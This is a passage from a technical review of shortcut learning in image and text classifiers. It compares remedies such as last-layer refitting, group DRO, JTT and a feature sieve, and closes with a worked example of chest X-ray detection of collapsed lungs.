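Early suppression is based on the assumption that the shortcut keeps the network from learning the core feature. But if refitting one linear layer is enough to remove the reliance on the shortcut, the network must have already learned the core feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that most forgetting arises at the last layer, which supports the view that the network learns the core feature despite the shortcut.

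In the 100% column of Ghaznavi and colleagues' results, the network was trained on Waterbirds images that included no waterbirds on land, yet a new last layer classified the worst group correctly 83–86% of the time. The network started from ImageNet weights, which probably already distinguished many kinds of bird. The experiment therefore shows that training on the shortcut didn't destroy the bird features, but not that a network would learn them in the presence of the shortcut.

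In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) try to reconcile the two views by proposing that a network learns the complex feature but stores many more copies of the simple one. To test this, they trained a small convolutional network to distinguish 1s on red backgrounds from 5s on green backgrounds. Of the 32 features just below the output, 26 had a correlation above 90% with the colour, and only 4 had a correlation that high with the shape.

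Duplicates matter because of how the last layer learns. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training tends towards the one with the largest margin. Suppose colour and shape each equal the label, +1 or −1, plus noise between −0.5 and 0.5, and the last layer receives $d$ copies of the colour and one of the shape. The largest-margin classifier gives each of the $d+1$ inputs the same weight, so the totals are

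$$w_{\text{colour}} = \frac{2d}{d+1}, \qquad w_{\text{shape}} = \frac{2}{d+1}.$$

With five copies, colour has a total weight of 1.67 and shape has 0.33. A class +1 image with the wrong colour then gets an output of $0.33-1.67=-1.33$, so the classifier misclassifies it even though the shape feature is correct.

Their remedy refits the last layer with an extra penalty. Let $f$ be the features, $W$ the last layer's weights and $T$ a second small network that tries to reconstruct $f$ from the output. The loss is

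$$\ell(W^{\top}f,\,y) + \lambda\,\lVert f - T(W^{\top}f)\rVert .$$

The output has to retain information about every feature, so it can't leave out the shape. In the simple example, this requirement provably gives colour and shape equal total weights, however many copies of the colour there are. The method needs neither group labels nor balanced data. On the digits, it raised accuracy with random background colours from 59.1% to 64.9%, where guessing gives 50%.

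That gain is small because the classifier still uses the colour even when the penalty makes the two weights equal. In the example, the image with the wrong colour now gets an output of zero, which is a tie. Lowering the colour's weight below the shape's requires either data in which the colour is wrong or an assumption about which feature to distrust.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also finds both features in a network trained in the standard way on coloured digits. The researchers froze the network and refitted its last layer twice, once to recognise the digit and once to recognise the colour, with a penalty that drives unneeded weights to zero. Of the 32 neurons, three were enough for the digit and a different one was enough for the colour. This result need not conflict with the 26 colour features that Addepalli and colleagues counted,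 because the penalty keeps as few neurons as possible and would discard nearly all of 26 copies of the colour feature.

The evidence for unlearned features comes from harder tasks and networks with random starting weights. Yunis combined the middle layers of five networks from early rounds and trained a linear probe to tell cars from trucks. It reached 65.1%, so the networks had learned a little about the photographs. A probe on five networks from late rounds reached 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The difference is about one standard deviation, so the swapping test is better evidence that blocking made the networks learn more. Hermann and Lampinen's XOR feature is a clearer case of a feature that was never learned, because even nonlinear decoders could barely recover it from networks that relied on an easier feature.

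SPARE's theory gives limited support to the same conclusion. Yang, Gan and colleagues prove that, at a certain point early in training, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$ to the output for a typical matching image, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise-to-strength ratios of the spurious and core features. If the spurious feature's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, this bound is about 0.14, compared with a target output of 1. The theorem covers only that early point, so it does not establish their claim that the network "will not learn the core features" of the majority. The network could still learn them later, as LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest it does when the data contain enough conflicting examples.

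The two views therefore apply under different conditions. When the network is pretrained and the core feature resembles what it learned in pretraining, the network usually represents that feature already, and refitting the last layer is enough. When training starts from random weights, the shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly, and the core feature takes many layers to compute, the network may learn little about the core feature that a new last layer could use. Refitting the last layer on some images where the shortcut and the core feature conflict, then testing it on other such images, can show which case applies and takes little compute.

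Early suppression and refitting can also complement each other. In Tiwari and Shenoy's test on CIFAR-MNIST, the sieve made the photograph easier to decode but barely improved the predictions. Refitting the last layer might have helped the network use the photograph better, though they don't report trying this.

### Rankings on text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compares remedies for text classifiers and finds opposite rankings on two tasks. It prompts a language model to propose surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", as short programs. It keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, then edits sentences to remove each pattern and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. The programs for patterns whose removal changes predictions also define the groups for the remedies, so people don't have to label anything.

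In a test of inference between sentences, BERT trained on MultiNLI in the standard way scored 52.4% on HANS, a challenge set where word overlap is misleading. The best remedy scored 65.0%. It combines BERT with a shallow model that sees only the shortcuts, which leaves BERT to learn the rest. Refitting only the last layer lowered the score on ordinary test data by 3.4 points, with no compensating gain.

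On CivilComments, refitting the last layer worked best, raising worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the published 70.1% for DFR with hand-labelled groups. The combination that worked best on HANS reached 64.7%. Ravuru and Srivastava's explanation is that a frozen network can't reweight syntactic patterns spread over three labels. One would expect this kind of failure if BERT hadn't learned the needed features in a usable form.

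They also tested LEACE, which erases chosen directions from a finished representation in one calculation. It lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points, but improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 65.4%. Unlike the sieve, LEACE doesn't let the network learn replacement features, so the loss on MultiNLI is little evidence of how erasure during training would affect accuracy.

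JTT is missing from their CivilComments results because standard training got only about 3% of examples wrong, too few for the upweighting to work. Idrissi and colleagues got 67.8% with JTT on this dataset by stopping the first model after one or two epochs, so the shortage of errors came from how long the first model trained, not from a lack of conflicting comments.

The best remedy also depends on the network. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT, did not rely on three patterns that BERT used, and with standard training it scored 74.5% on HANS, well above BERT's best score with a remedy. But on CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy with standard training was 3.3 points lower than BERT's. In sentiment classification, where words such as "wonderful" are legitimate evidence, UNMASK correctly found no pattern to remove, and applying remedies anyway changed accuracy on film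 reviews by 0.2 points or less.

### Matching the method to the dataset

The next table summarises the main options. "Shortcut labels" record the value of the spurious feature, and costs are relative to standard training.

| | Labels needed besides the class | Added training cost | With no conflicting examples | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group subsampling | Shortcut labels for training and validation | None, and epochs are much shorter | Can't balance an empty group | 89.1% on Waterbirds from 224 images |
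| Group DRO | Shortcut labels for training and validation | Little | 56.5% on Waterbirds | 8.4 points ahead of the next method on MultiNLI |
| JTT and LfF | Shortcut labels for validation | A second network | About 61% on Waterbirds | JTT's 86.4% on the usual Waterbirds |
| SPARE | None required | Little | No exceptions to cluster | Gains on Restricted ImageNet without validation labels |
| DFR | Shortcut labels for a held-out set | Minutes or less | 48.2% on Waterbirds, but 83.3% if the held-out set has some | Steady accuracy from 70% to 100% correlation |
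| AFR and LFR | Shortcut labels for validation | Minutes or less | Nothing to upweight, unless the held-out set has some | LFR's 86.3% with a network trained at 100% |
| Diverse ensembles | Shifted data to choose a member | One classifier or network per member | Can find the core feature but not identify it | Yunis's later networks, which use the photographs |
| Superclass guidance | The name of the broader category | CLIP heat maps and a larger model | 79.7% on Waterbirds | The same result |
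| Feature sieve | None required, but shifted validation data help | A quarter to a half more per run, and a long search | Can still erase the shortcut | Gains on BAR, whose training set has no conflicting images |

Suppose a hospital wants to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the task in which Murali and colleagues found that a network relied on chest drains. The hospital has 10,000 training images, of which 1,000 show a collapsed lung. Of these 1,000 patients, 950 have a drain and 50 don't because they haven't been treated yet. Among the other 9,000 people, 90 still have a drain from an earlier treatment. A classifier that detects only drains would get 140 images wrong, for an accuracy of 98.6%, and would miss every untreated patient.

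The shortcut is known and visible, so staff can label it in about 28 hours, at ten seconds an image. The hospital can then use the remedies in the first two rows of the table. Subsampling would leave four groups of 50, or 200 images, nearly as many as for Waterbirds. But pretraining on ordinary photographs helps far more with birds than with lungs, so 200 X-rays may not be enough, and group DRO, which keeps all the images, is the safer choice. DFR is also quick to try, but holding out a fifth of the data would provide only about 10 untreated patients, and so a balanced set of 40 images. Holding out half of the untreated patients would give 100 images.

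If all 1,000 patients have a drain and none of the other 9,000 people do, Group DRO, subsampling, JTT and SPARE have no exceptions to work with. Superclass guidance looks unpromising too, because a heat map for "lung" would include the drain lying over it, and CLIP may not work well on X-rays. The hospital needs some images of untreated patients whichever remedy it tries, because it can't tell whether the remedy has worked without them.

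A team might get 100 images of untreated patients with a collapsed lung from a second hospital. It should also get images of healthy people from there, because otherwise the network could learn to recognise the second hospital's scanner. The team can refit the last layer on half of the new images and test the result on the other half. If the refitted classifier finds most of the untreated patients, the network had already learned what a collapsed lung looks like, and the team needs no further remedy after an afternoon's work.

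If the refitted classifier still misses them, the feature is probably missing, and the sieve becomes worth trying. The hospital can then use the first half of the new images as the shifted validation set for choosing the sieve's settings. Murali and colleagues' depth plot for this task had small peaks at layers 4 and 40 of a 121-layer network, so the hospital should probe for the drain at both depths before choosing where to attach the auxiliary classifier. After training, the hospital can refit the last layer again on the first half of the images and keep the second half for the final test.
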